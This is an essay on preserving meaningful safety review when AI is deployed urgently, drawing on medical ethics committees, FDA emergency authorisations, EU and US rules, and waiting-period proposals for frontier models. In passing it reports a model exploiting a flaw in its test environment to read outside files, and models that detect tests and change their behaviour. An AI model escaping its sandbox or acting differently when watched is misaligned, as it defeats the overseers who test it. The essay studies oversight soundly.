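# Keeping safety review meaningful when AI is deployed in a crisis

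## What safety review does, and how a crisis puts pressure on it

A safety review is the set of checks people make on an AI system before using it. It ends in a decision to proceed, to proceed with conditions, or to stop. A review can ordinarily take weeks or months, but in an emergency the reviewers may have only days or hours, and somebody has to choose which checks still happen. This problem arose in medicine well before it arose in AI. In medicine, ethics committees rule on research and regulators rule on products.

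An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, is an independent group that must approve research on people before it starts. *Getting ethical approval for your research*, a chapter by Lo, Lam and Chan in the World Health Organization's guidance on research in health emergencies, explains that the committee can approve a study, reject it, require changes to it, or stop it after it has begun. Its members usually include both scientists and people from other backgrounds. When a study carries more than minimal risk, two members present it to the whole committee, and they discuss it until they reach a consensus. The committee reviews the study's progress at intervals, and researchers must apply to renew their approval before it expires.

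Review committees have long had a quick route for low-risk studies, in which two members reply within ten working days. In an emergency, the urgent studies may also be the risky ones, so committees need a fast-track review that applies the usual standards on a much shorter timetable. The WHO's committee first used fast-track review during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, taking an average of six working days per application.

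A regulator's emergency authorisation goes further, because it lowers the standard of evidence as well as shortening the timetable. It is a temporary permission to use a product before the evidence normally required is complete. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it, and FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* sets out the main conditions. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such permissions, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. The FDA needs only a reasonable belief that the product "may be effective", which FDA slides on the scheme describe as a lower level of evidence than ordinary approval requires.

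A lower standard can still require substantial evidence. For COVID-19 vaccines, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained*, the agency expected at least half of the vaccinated people in the final-stage trial to have two months of follow-up after their full course. It also expected a safety database of well over 3,000 vaccinated people, each followed for serious harms for at least a month. Manufacturers were to continue their trials after authorisation and follow up vaccine recipients. Temporary authorisations can last for years, however. The declaration behind the COVID-19 drug authorisations took effect in March 2020, and the remaining ones end on 29 June 2027, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*.

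The safety review of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) differs from both, chiefly because the company that built the model does most of the reviewing. A recent example is the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American AI company Anthropic published in September 2026. A system card is a developer's public report on how it tested a model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has more safeguards than Mythos, which goes to vetted users.

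Part of that review tested for dangerous abilities. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Other tests checked whether the model lies, ignores explicit limits or goes along with misuse. Outside evaluators also ran tests, and one saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic says these evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions. The company publishes the card after deciding to launch.

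Most of these results come from the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training). The version people will use exists only once training is over, so even without an emergency, every test of it has to fit between the end of training and the launch. Another weakness of the tests is that some models can now tell them from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a large expert survey of the evidence. Extra time does not solve this problem, but a reviewer with a month is more likely to notice it than a reviewer with one day.

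### Three kinds of urgency

People plead urgency for AI in three situations, and the cost of waiting is different in each.

An AI system might help in an outside emergency, such as an epidemic or a flood, and waiting to deploy it means losing whatever good it would have done in the meantime. But there is a loss only if the system works, and a large part of the review's purpose is to find out whether it does.

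Suppose a hypothetical tool for ranking hospital patients has a 70% chance of working and saving ten lives a day, and a 30% chance of misdirecting care and causing twenty deaths a day until somebody notices. A three-day check would have a 50% chance of catching a bad tool. In expectation, waiting for the check loses 0.7 × 10 × 3 = 21 lives. If a bad tool would run for 60 days before anyone noticed, the check saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 × 60 = 180 lives, and skipping it would be reckless. But if staff would notice the problem within three days, the check saves only 9 lives, and the hospital does better to start at once and watch closely. Whether to wait therefore depends less on how bad the emergency is than on how long a mistake would last and whether anyone could undo it. Governments made different choices during COVID-19. *Is There a Place for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Pandemics?*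 describes some countries as putting more weight on using AI to control the virus, at some ethical sacrifice, and others as putting more weight on ethical use, even if control of the virus came more slowly.

Sometimes the emergency is an AI system that is already in use and doing harm. Delay prolongs the harm, so acting quickly is the cautious choice. Switching a system off calls for much less checking than switching a new one on, because officials can usually reverse a mistaken shutdown, though not always, since a hospital or a power company may have come to depend on the system. The decision is harder when the proposed remedy is another AI system. For example, criminals can exploit software flaws that AI discovers, and a defender with a strong model might find and fix those flaws first. But criminals could use the defender's model just as effectively to find flaws, so it needs a proper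 review too, however urgent the attack is.

Competition also produces deadlines. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank commentary on that survey, describes the difficult trade-offs companies face between speed to market and thorough safety testing. When a company launches a month late, it loses revenue or position, while the public mostly just waits a month longer for a product. The argument for speed is harder to dismiss when countries compete, because delay might also harm the public if it let a less careful rival state pull ahead. That depends on how close the rival is and whether a few weeks of testing would change who leads, and the people best placed to judge are often the ones who want to launch. Epidemics subside, though the paperwork can take seven years to catch up, but competition has no natural end, so a shortcut taken because of it is likely to become the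 normal procedure.

### How to recognise a formality

A review is a formality if nothing the reviewers found could have changed the outcome. This can be true of a review that takes six months and false of one that takes six days. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviews are formalities, since a committee that approves everything may simply be receiving good applications. Outsiders can seldom see directly what would have happened if the findings had been bad, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

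One sign is that the reviewers cannot refuse in practice, even if the rules allow it. Lo and colleagues warn that financial interests in a study can make it difficult for an institution's own ethics committee to reject it or demand large changes, and they suggest that regional or national committees may have more legitimacy. This worry applies even more to staff reviewing their own company's main product.

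Another sign is that the findings change nothing. An outsider can check for this by comparing the plan before the review with the plan after it. Some frontier model reviews have had effects by this measure. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattack tasks than its predecessors, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin in the filters around it, even though this blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic also decided against general release of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, which at one stage went through a 24-hour review, because of the large jump in its abilities. It gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Both accounts are the company's own, though customers and rivals can see for themselves when a product is withheld.

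The last sign that a review was not real is that nobody follows up on it. A hurried approval nearly always rests on promises to finish a trial, report accidents or add a safeguard by a certain date. If nobody checks that these promises are kept, the approval is in practice unconditional. Ethics committees guard against this by letting approvals expire.

A sound review can show one of these signs by chance, for example when a good plan needs no changes, but it is hard to think of a sound review that would show all of them.

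### The call for "ethics with urgency"

In June 2020, as COVID-19 spread and developers offered AI tools against it, four Cambridge researchers asked how ethical review could keep up. In *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Tzachor, Whittlestone, Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that AI could save lives in a pandemic and that the need for speed raised hard ethical questions. Their institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, summarised the proposal in *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020). On this view, people who deploy AI urgently must still oversee it, and must do so just as fast. At a minimum, that means a rapid exercise to foresee what might go wrong, a process for making sure the system behaves as intended, and independent ethical oversight that continues while people use it.

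The proposal also claims that these steps could bring useful technology into service sooner. Two arguments of unequal strength support this. The first is about public trust. A contact-tracing app does little unless many people install it, so an app that people distrust may fail however early it arrives. This argument is weaker for a tool that ranks patients inside a hospital, because the patients don't choose whether to use it. The second is about preparation. In an interview, *If AI is going to help us in a crisis* (Heaven, 2020), Whittlestone argued that a system is quicker to deploy in a crisis if developers build ethics in from the start, an approach the interview calls "ethics by design". *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) later adopted it as a requirement for software that tracks disasters through social media posts. This argument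 seems right, but it offers less to a reviewer who has only a few days to assess an unfamiliar system.

CSER's summary does not address that reviewer's practical questions. It gives no timetable and does not specify how much evidence would be needed to show that a system behaves "as intended". It also leaves open who would appoint the independent overseers and whether they could halt a deployment.

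Cave and colleagues (2021), including Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote in *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, that ethical processes should be "accelerated, but not abandoned" in a pandemic. They warned that abandoning these processes could cause side effects that outweigh the benefit and a lasting loss of public trust. They organised their advice around the four principles that doctors already use.

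Beneficence, or doing good, requires developers to say exactly who will benefit and how, since "it will save lives" can justify almost anything. Storing everyone's location indefinitely is disproportionate if contact tracing works without it. Non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, requires checking what a system leaves out. A model that ranks patients by their risk of death ignores long COVID, and hospitals that relied on it alone might increase the total harm. A review of 145 prediction models for COVID-19 diagnosis, 57 of them using AI to read medical images, also found a high risk of statistical bias in every one. Respect for autonomy means that a diagnostic tool should show doctors its assumptions and uncertainty so they can weigh its advice. Justice means asking who is missing from the data. By a 2019 estimate, only 41.5% of people worldwide had smartphones, which limits both who can use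 a health app and whose data train it.

Their most practical demand is that governments settle in advance whom to consult in a health crisis and how, so that consultation can happen quickly and the public can hold decision-makers to the procedure. A government would then not have to design the review while carrying it out.

The article leaves the hardest decisions open, in part deliberately. Cave and colleagues say that no single checklist exists for officials to follow mechanically. They set no deadlines and do not say which principle should yield when two conflict. Such a conflict arose in Britain when officials wanted a contact-tracing app that gathered data centrally to help predict disease, and legal and security experts objected on privacy grounds. Britain chose the decentralised design. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) at least suggests looking for an answer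 in the Siracusa Principles of 1985, which concern how far states may limit rights in an emergency. A more serious gap is that the *BMJ* article gives the final decision to politicians and public health officials, after wide consultation, without the independent oversight included in the 2020 proposal. Engineers, ethicists and affected groups are consulted, but none of them can refuse approval, so an official could follow the advice faithfully and still run a review that is only a formality.

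### Why the evidence comes from outbreaks

Neither proposal reports a trial of a shortened review. The best evidence of what happens when reviewers hurry comes from disease outbreaks, partly because there are so many cases. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) count more than 400 emergency authorisations for COVID-19 in the United States in about thirteen months, for products from ventilators to vaccines. The FDA has also used the same legal power for Ebola, Zika, MERS and mpox, so researchers can compare one emergency with the next.

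The agencies also publish records of their decisions. For many products, the FDA publishes the letter of authorisation, the fact sheets for doctors and patients, and the scientific reasoning. It also keeps an archive of revoked authorisations. Because it expects manufacturers to continue their trials, better evidence often arrives later, and anyone can compare it with the original decision. Ethics committees publish less about individual studies, but the WHO commissioned an independent evaluation of its own committee's work from 2018 to 2023, including the pandemic.

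The public record of safety review is less complete for AI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) counts twelve companies that published safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025, and adds that implementation can be mixed. For any particular model, the main public record is usually the system card, in which the developer describes a review it mostly ran itself.

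## Who may order a shortened review, and who may refuse approval

A shortened review starts when someone with authority suspends the usual timetable, and it ends when someone grants or refuses approval. If the same person does both, declaring an emergency becomes a way to get approval. American drug law partly separates the two powers. The health secretary declares the emergency and the FDA rules on each product, but the FDA is part of the secretary's own department, and its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine in 2020 led many people to doubt that it had ruled freely. The declaration's scope and end date also matter, because a declaration that covers everything and never lapses replaces the ordinary rules.

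AI has few emergency rules so far, and they divide these powers in quite different ways.

### The emergency exception in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including ranking emergency calls and sorting patients in emergency care. Before such a system goes into service, its provider must normally complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. In an emergency, *Article 46* allows a system to be used while that assessment is still under way.

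Suppose a river is flooding and a civil protection agency wants an AI system that ranks rescue calls, but the provider is only halfway through the assessment. The ordinary emergency route starts with a "duly justified request" to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in that country. The authority can agree only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. Its permission covers a specific system, in that country only, for a limited period while the assessment continues.

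The exception relaxes the timetable but not the standard, because the authority may authorise the system only if it concludes that the system complies with the Act's requirements. This makes the exception closer to a fast-track review than to an FDA emergency authorisation. But the authority has only a few days to reach the conclusion that the full procedure exists to establish, and Article 46 doesn't specify what evidence is enough. A careful authority would test the system on past rescue calls, but if a frightened authority accepted the provider's assurances instead, it would be hard to show that it had broken the law.

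If homes are already flooded, the agency can start using the system before it has permission. Law enforcement and civil protection authorities may do this with a specific system in an urgent situation, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the request is refused, the agency must immediately stop using the system and discard everything it produced. This strict rule makes sense for police work, where it would prevent officers from keeping a list of suspects generated by a rejected system. It does less for flood victims, because deleting a ranking doesn't undo the delay if a boat has already gone to the wrong street.

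Other governments can then object. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about the authorisation, though it need not share sensitive operational data about police work. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, an authorisation granted on the ordinary emergency route counts as justified. If somebody does, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it isn't, the national authority must withdraw it. The law thus allows a very quick start and leaves most of the argument until afterwards, when there is more time. But the system can keep running in the meantime, and the worst of a flood may well be over in 15 days.

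The weakest part of Article 46 is that it sets no maximum number of days for a permission. Permission lasts as long as the assessment does, and the only deadline for the assessment is a duty to finish "without undue delay", so a provider that works slowly keeps its permission for longer. An authority could fix this by writing an end date into each authorisation and letting the permission lapse then unless the provider has made progress.

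The exception in Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but for now there is little to be exempted from. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed the sections of the Act that contain the high-risk requirements. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's own high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. (For many of those products, such as medical devices, only the emergency exceptions in the other laws count.) The amendment did not change Article 46, which is in a later section of the same chapter, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* shows. An agency that wants the flood system in the summer of 2027 therefore needs no exception under this Act, and it has until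 2 August 2030 to comply unless somebody significantly redesigns the system.

The amendment also made it unclear who would handle some requests. It made the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, solely responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office gets the powers that market surveillance authorities hold under one section of the Act, but Article 46 is in a different section. Lawyers could disagree about whether such a developer should take an emergency request to the Office or to a national authority, and it would be better to settle that before an emergency such as a flood.

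### Waivers and early access in the United States

White House memorandum M-25-21, as issued, lets American federal agencies excuse themselves from its minimum practices for "high-impact" AI even when there is no emergency. These practices include testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and human oversight, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The memorandum, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) dates to 3 April 2025, also told agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI, manage its risks and appoint chief AI officers. Later guidance may have changed the details.

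An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The officer must certify the waiver every year and can revoke it. The agency must track its waivers, disclose them publicly, and report them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that issued the memorandum. The terms are easier for small, short pilot projects, which are exempt if the officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

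The waiver could be justified if a rule requires a person to confirm every wildfire alarm and thousands of alarms arrive in one night, because people could die if the agency follows the rule. The "critical operations" ground is much looser, because any six-week test impedes something, and the official who judges whether that matters works for the agency that wants the tool. Under Article 46, the agency in the flood has to persuade a separate authority. With this waiver, OMB and the public are only informed, which may embarrass the agency but doesn't by itself stop it. A year between certifications is also far too long for a tool that was rushed into service in an afternoon.

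The Department of Homeland Security has gone further than Article 46. Its updated AI directive lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the prohibitions on certain uses, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Experts have raised the alarm about this. Article 46 suspends only one procedure and leaves the Act's outright bans in place.

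The main American measure covering companies' own frontier models is an executive order of June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so it lets officials examine a model but not refuse approval. However, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and describes the result as licensing in all but name.

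The order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so giving a government tester two days' access would comply, and no tester is guaranteed enough time. Outsiders also can't tell what a company must submit in writing, who may shorten the period, or whether a clearance ever expires. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process were confidential. In September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked the administration to give all senators a classified briefing and explain its testing framework (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and security*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy is justified because test results can reveal how to misuse a model, but a description of the procedure,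 including its deadlines and which offices can refuse approval, would not help an attacker.

### One checkpoint for one incident

A frontier model can do harm during internal deployment, before its release. The most precise emergency exception for that stage is so far only a proposal, which Anna Wang (posting as annawang, 2026) set out in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*.

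Under Wang's ordinary rule, a developer that wants to use a new checkpoint sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights (the numbers it learned in training). Nobody in the company may then use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing and further training until a fixed number of calendar days has passed. A legislature would start the wait at 10 days and might raise it to 90. Wang chose not to block training of the next checkpoint, partly because doing so would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule covers a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A developer that wrongly claims to be exempt faces a penalty.

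In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, solely for responding to a specific incident. In Wang's example, a harmful model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. A standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes the release within a set number of days, which the proposal doesn't specify. Changing even one weight changes the checkpoint's hash, so if the auditor can check what is running, a company can't get permission for a modest patched model and then run a stronger one in its place.

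Companies may present competition as an emergency, and one that is losing ground to a rival may honestly believe it is in a crisis. Wang's exception holds up fairly well against this. A rival's launch is not an incident in which a model is doing damage, and the developer doesn't decide whether it counts as one. More importantly, even if the auditor agrees that it does, the company gains little commercially, because it can use the checkpoint only against the incident, not to speed up its research. The other rules are easier to stretch, because "critical operations" or "key industrial assets" could describe almost any large national company that was falling behind.

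Half-true claims will be more difficult. Suppose criminals are using a rival's model to break into hospitals, and a developer asks to use its newest checkpoint to find the vulnerabilities first. The attacks are real, but they might go on for months, and engineers using the model to check hospital software can easily use it for other work too. To keep the permission narrow, an auditor would need logs of every use, an end date, and some evidence that the company's older, already cleared model can't do the job. The higher body also decides late, so it can end the use but can't take back code the model has already written.

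How often companies claim an emergency will depend on how much they lose by waiting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

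These figures come from one model of a future that is very hard to forecast, but they suggest that a company that waited 60 days while its rivals did not wait could fall months behind. That is enough to make its executives look for an emergency to justify a shorter review. If every company has to wait, none falls behind the others and the temptation is much weaker. So a waiting rule that binds the whole industry also makes abuse of its emergency exception less likely, at least until a foreign rival ignores the rule.

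### Reviewers who do not work for the builder

All of this depends on an auditor who can refuse approval. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that works in wars and epidemics, needed such a reviewer when it began to do more research of its own, and it created an ethics review board in 2001. *Innovations in research ethics governance in humanitarian settings* (Schopper, Dawson and colleagues, 2015) explains that board members may not have a working relationship with MSF while they serve. The board also will not approve a study without approval from an ethics committee in the country where the study takes place. It waives this requirement only very rarely, for example where no such committee exists or where MSF is working with people whom the country's authorities persecute.

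The local committee may matter as much as the ban on working ties. MSF founded the board, and the two have talked for years. Schopper and colleagues, who write from the board's point of view, call this a "trustful and respectful partnership". The relationship improves applications and probably helps the board answer urgent ones within days. But board members who get on well with applicants may find it harder to turn them down. A committee in the affected country has less of a friendship to protect, and its members live closer to the people who would bear the harm.

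Requiring two approvals blocks more sound plans as well as more dangerous ones. Suppose each reviewer misses a dangerous fault 30% of the time and wrongly refuses a sound plan 10% of the time. If they judge independently, both miss the fault only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), but at least one of them refuses a sound plan 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). In an emergency, wrong refusals can also lead to deaths. If both reviewers rely on the same test results from the developer, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the chance that both miss a fault rises from 9% towards 30%. A second reviewer is therefore worth the delay mainly when that reviewer can look at something the first one didn't.

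Inside AI companies, staff usually advise and management decides. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a 2023 commentary on OpenAI's first safety framework, objected that the framework contained no veto points, so leaders could decide to proceed as easily as to halt. The commentary proposed requiring all four groups in the process to approve a risky deployment, and letting any of them halt everything immediately in an emergency. It mentioned the space shuttle *Challenger*, which managers launched in 1986 over engineers' objections. OpenAI has since revised its framework, but the objection applies to any company with the same arrangement. One argument for letting management decide is that a committee that bears none of the consequences of delay may refuse too readily. In a hurried review, however, the people who set the deadline also gain from meeting it.

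Companies have responded by bringing in more outsiders. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, though questions remained about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. The biggest change is in access. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The doubt is reasonable because employee-like access lets an evaluator see a problem, but ordinary employees can't stop a launch, and Anthropic could end an arrangement it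 entered voluntarily.

Evaluators also need time, and miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what is known about how much they get. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers, and an evaluation standard called AEF-1 has the same figure for substantially new systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before OpenAI released it on 7 August. That was apparently the longest documented period among recent models at the time. METR tested for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to make changes before release.

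In an emergency, nobody will have 20 business days for a review. An evaluator who is new to the company may spend the first day of a two-day review getting accounts to work. Embedded evaluators already know the earlier models and the company's tests, so they are even more useful in a fast review than in a slow one. But the longer they work alongside the staff, the more they need the protections that MSF gave its board, including a separate body whose approval the company must also get.

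### Whether governments should be able to block a release

For frontier models, the state is the obvious candidate for that separate body. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its safety tests. A public agency, or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government, would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The company's companion proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with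 repeated violations.

The main argument for giving government this power is that most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. If a model helps somebody shut down a power grid, the victims include millions who never used it, and the developer's profits won't reflect their losses until it is too late. Voluntary promises also bind only the companies that make them, and the least careful company is unlikely to make one. With government power, outside evaluations would matter more, because a bad report would go to somebody who could act on it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in advocating this, since a large company can afford to comply more easily than a smaller competitor can. But the thresholds exempt small firms, and the same law could stop Anthropic's own products.

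Amodei describes two objections to regulation. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and people find it hard to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Rules that officials write too early can therefore impose pointless work and miss the real danger. Amodei thinks these objections were decisive in 2023 and 2024 but no longer are, because some of the risks, especially in cybersecurity, are now plain to see. That answers the worry about foresight better than the worry about information. A regulator with three days to judge a new model will know much less about it than the developer, and would have to depend heavily on the evaluators.

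A more serious worry is that an official who can block a release could abuse that power to punish a company for its politics or favour its rival. Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. The American government's conduct in 2026 lends this some support, since it used export controls and then kept its testing framework confidential. But that conduct also shows that a government can stop a release without a dedicated law. A narrow statute would probably restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, if it required written reasons, allowed appeals to a court, and made each block expire unless the government renewed it. Anthropic's proposal goes part of the way by covering only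 four risks and calling for safeguards against misuse. The law should also require written reasons for hurried approvals, because a government that badly wants a model for its own crisis may ask for the shortcut itself.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post in the newsletter AI Futures Notes, warns against holding back public release unless the delay also covers development and internal deployment. If only public release is delayed, the company can keep using the model to build its successor, while outside researchers have less chance to examine it. The waits that Wang and Amodei propose would start earlier, before internal use. But Amodei's wait applies only to AI research, so a developer could still use an untested model for other work, such as running its own computer systems, on the first day.

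## How ethics committees cut review from months to days

Much of the time between applying to an ethics committee and getting its decision is spent waiting. The committee may meet only once a month, the researchers may take weeks to answer questions, and the office may send back an unsigned form. During COVID-19, committees in several countries cut this waiting so much that some answered within a day.

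The most detailed measurements come from the Netherlands. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021) takes review times from the national register for 28 COVID-19 studies that committees decided on between March and August 2020, and compares them with those of 443 ordinary studies from the same months of 2019. It also draws on questionnaires sent to committees and researchers, and on four group interviews. Of the 17 committees that replied, 16 had set up a fast track, each with its own design.

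| | COVID-19 studies, 2020 (28) | Ordinary studies, 2019 (443) |
|---|---|---|
| Median days from complete submission to decision (range) | 10.5 (1–70) | 98 (1–363) |
| Median days attributable to the committee (range) | 8 (1–56) | 50 (1–158) |
| Refusals | 2 | 0 |

The total wait fell to about a ninth of its former length, and the committees' part of it fell to about a sixth. Much of the rest is time applicants spend answering a committee's comments, in several rounds, before it decides.

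The Dutch figures suggest that committees accounted for only part of a normal wait, perhaps around half, so speeding up the reviewers alone would leave much of the delay in place. We can't find the applicants' median time by subtracting the committees' median of 50 days from the median total of 98. For example, if three studies took 60, 98 and 160 days in total, and the committee took 50, 20 and 150 of those days, the medians would match the Dutch figures. But the applicants would have taken 10, 78 and 10 days, which is a median of 10 rather than 48.

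The reported fast-track times may also be slightly too short. They are counted from when a submission is complete, and some committees began reading COVID-19 applications before that, so the times may leave out part of the work. The committees also entered the dates themselves, and IJkema and colleagues could not check them. But such errors could hardly explain a drop from 98 days to 10.5.

### Where the Dutch committees saved time

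Committees probably saved the most time by reviewing urgent applications before other work. If a committee decides ten applications a week and has 40 waiting, a new one normally waits four weeks. An urgent application moved to the front hardly waits at all, and it delays each of the others by only half a working day. But if urgent work takes five of the ten places every week, the last of the 40 waits eight weeks instead of four. If every applicant can claim urgency, nobody gains anything. Dutch committees avoided the worst of this because the pandemic had put much ordinary research on hold.

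Seven of the 16 committees set up an ad hoc subcommittee for COVID-19 studies. One of these subcommittees kept every discipline that Dutch law requires, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a lay member, and met whenever one or two applications came in. This avoided the wait for a scheduled meeting, which averages two weeks when a committee meets monthly.

Online meetings made these sudden gatherings possible. Members were at home with few outside appointments, and some were available even at weekends.

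Committees also accepted documents in stages. One initially asked only for the study plan and two dossiers on the drug, and accepted the rest later. Most committee respondents (86%) said they required the same documents as usual, but 81% said they were lenient about how complete the first submission was. The committees interviewed largely agreed that everything had to arrive before final approval. This let them start reading sooner while still basing approval on as much information as usual.

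The authorities temporarily stopped requiring an ink signature on the cover letter, and some committees reviewed applications without waiting for missing signatures. It is hard to see how either change could have endangered a patient.

The applicants hurried too, and some wrote shorter and simpler study plans because they had no time for more. One researcher, who had tended to make studies too complicated, called this almost a blessing in disguise. But some committee members thought a few plans would have been better with three more weeks of work.

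### What the speed cost

COVID-19 reviews were faster partly because other research had to wait. Five of the 21 committee respondents said that reviews of studies unrelated to COVID-19 were delayed, and the interviews suggest that amendments to existing studies were affected most. Office staff had to change their routines overnight and assemble the right people for each meeting by phone and email. Researchers found the offices hard to reach by phone, and one complained that a different contact person each time would ask again for things the researcher had already confirmed.

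Nobody had an overview of all the studies, so sixteen committees could each approve sensible studies and together approve more than the available patients could support. Committees worried about how much blood researchers were taking from patients enrolled in several studies at once, until one hospital began to register all the tests centrally. Trials also competed for a limited number of patients, and some started after the first wave had passed. One researcher, whose team was enrolling one patient every two weeks, believed the team could have finished if it had started a month earlier.

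### Whether the fast reviews were as good

Of the 21 committee respondents, 19 (90%) said their fast reviews were as good as ordinary ones, but only 13 (62%) said they had been as strict as usual. Four said they had been less strict and one stricter. Both answers could be accurate if reviewers relaxed only about minor matters, and some responses support this. Eight respondents said they had weighed administrative matters differently, but only one said so of ethical matters. One reviewer admitted to being less strict about spelling and polish. However, two respondents and four of the 20 researchers mentioned a difference in how committees treated research methods. This is more worrying because a badly designed trial can expose patients to risk without producing useful knowledge.

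The main weakness is that reviewers were judging their own work. IJkema and colleagues were also connected to an Amsterdam ethics committee, and a committee chair and a committee ethicist led the interviews. The researchers report no evidence that quality suffered, but a questionnaire was unlikely to reveal a decline. A better test would be to give the same applications to a second panel working at normal speed, then count the serious faults that only one panel noticed.

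The two refusals are better evidence that the fast track was not a formality, because they show that reviewers working quickly could still reject a study. If refusals had fallen at random among all 471 studies, the chance of both landing among the 28 COVID-19 studies would be 28/471 × 27/470, or about one in 300. The higher refusal rate may come from worse applications rather than stricter reviewers, since a third of the committee respondents thought the COVID-19 submissions were of lower quality than usual.

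### The British fast track

Dutch respondents wanted a single national procedure. Britain came closer to this, because the Health Research Authority coordinates much of the country's research approval. By late June 2020 the authority's fast track had handled more than 300 applications, according to its *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly* (2020). About 10% were studies that England's chief medical officer had identified as urgent, and these took less than 24 hours to review. A further 60% took less than 72 hours, and the rest up to a week.

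Full approval took seven days on average instead of about 80. According to the service's timeline, two of those days came before the committee's review and five between review and approval, compared with 18 and 62 under the standard process. More than three-quarters of a normal British wait therefore came after the review, so a hospital or agency that speeds up only the review meeting may save very little time.

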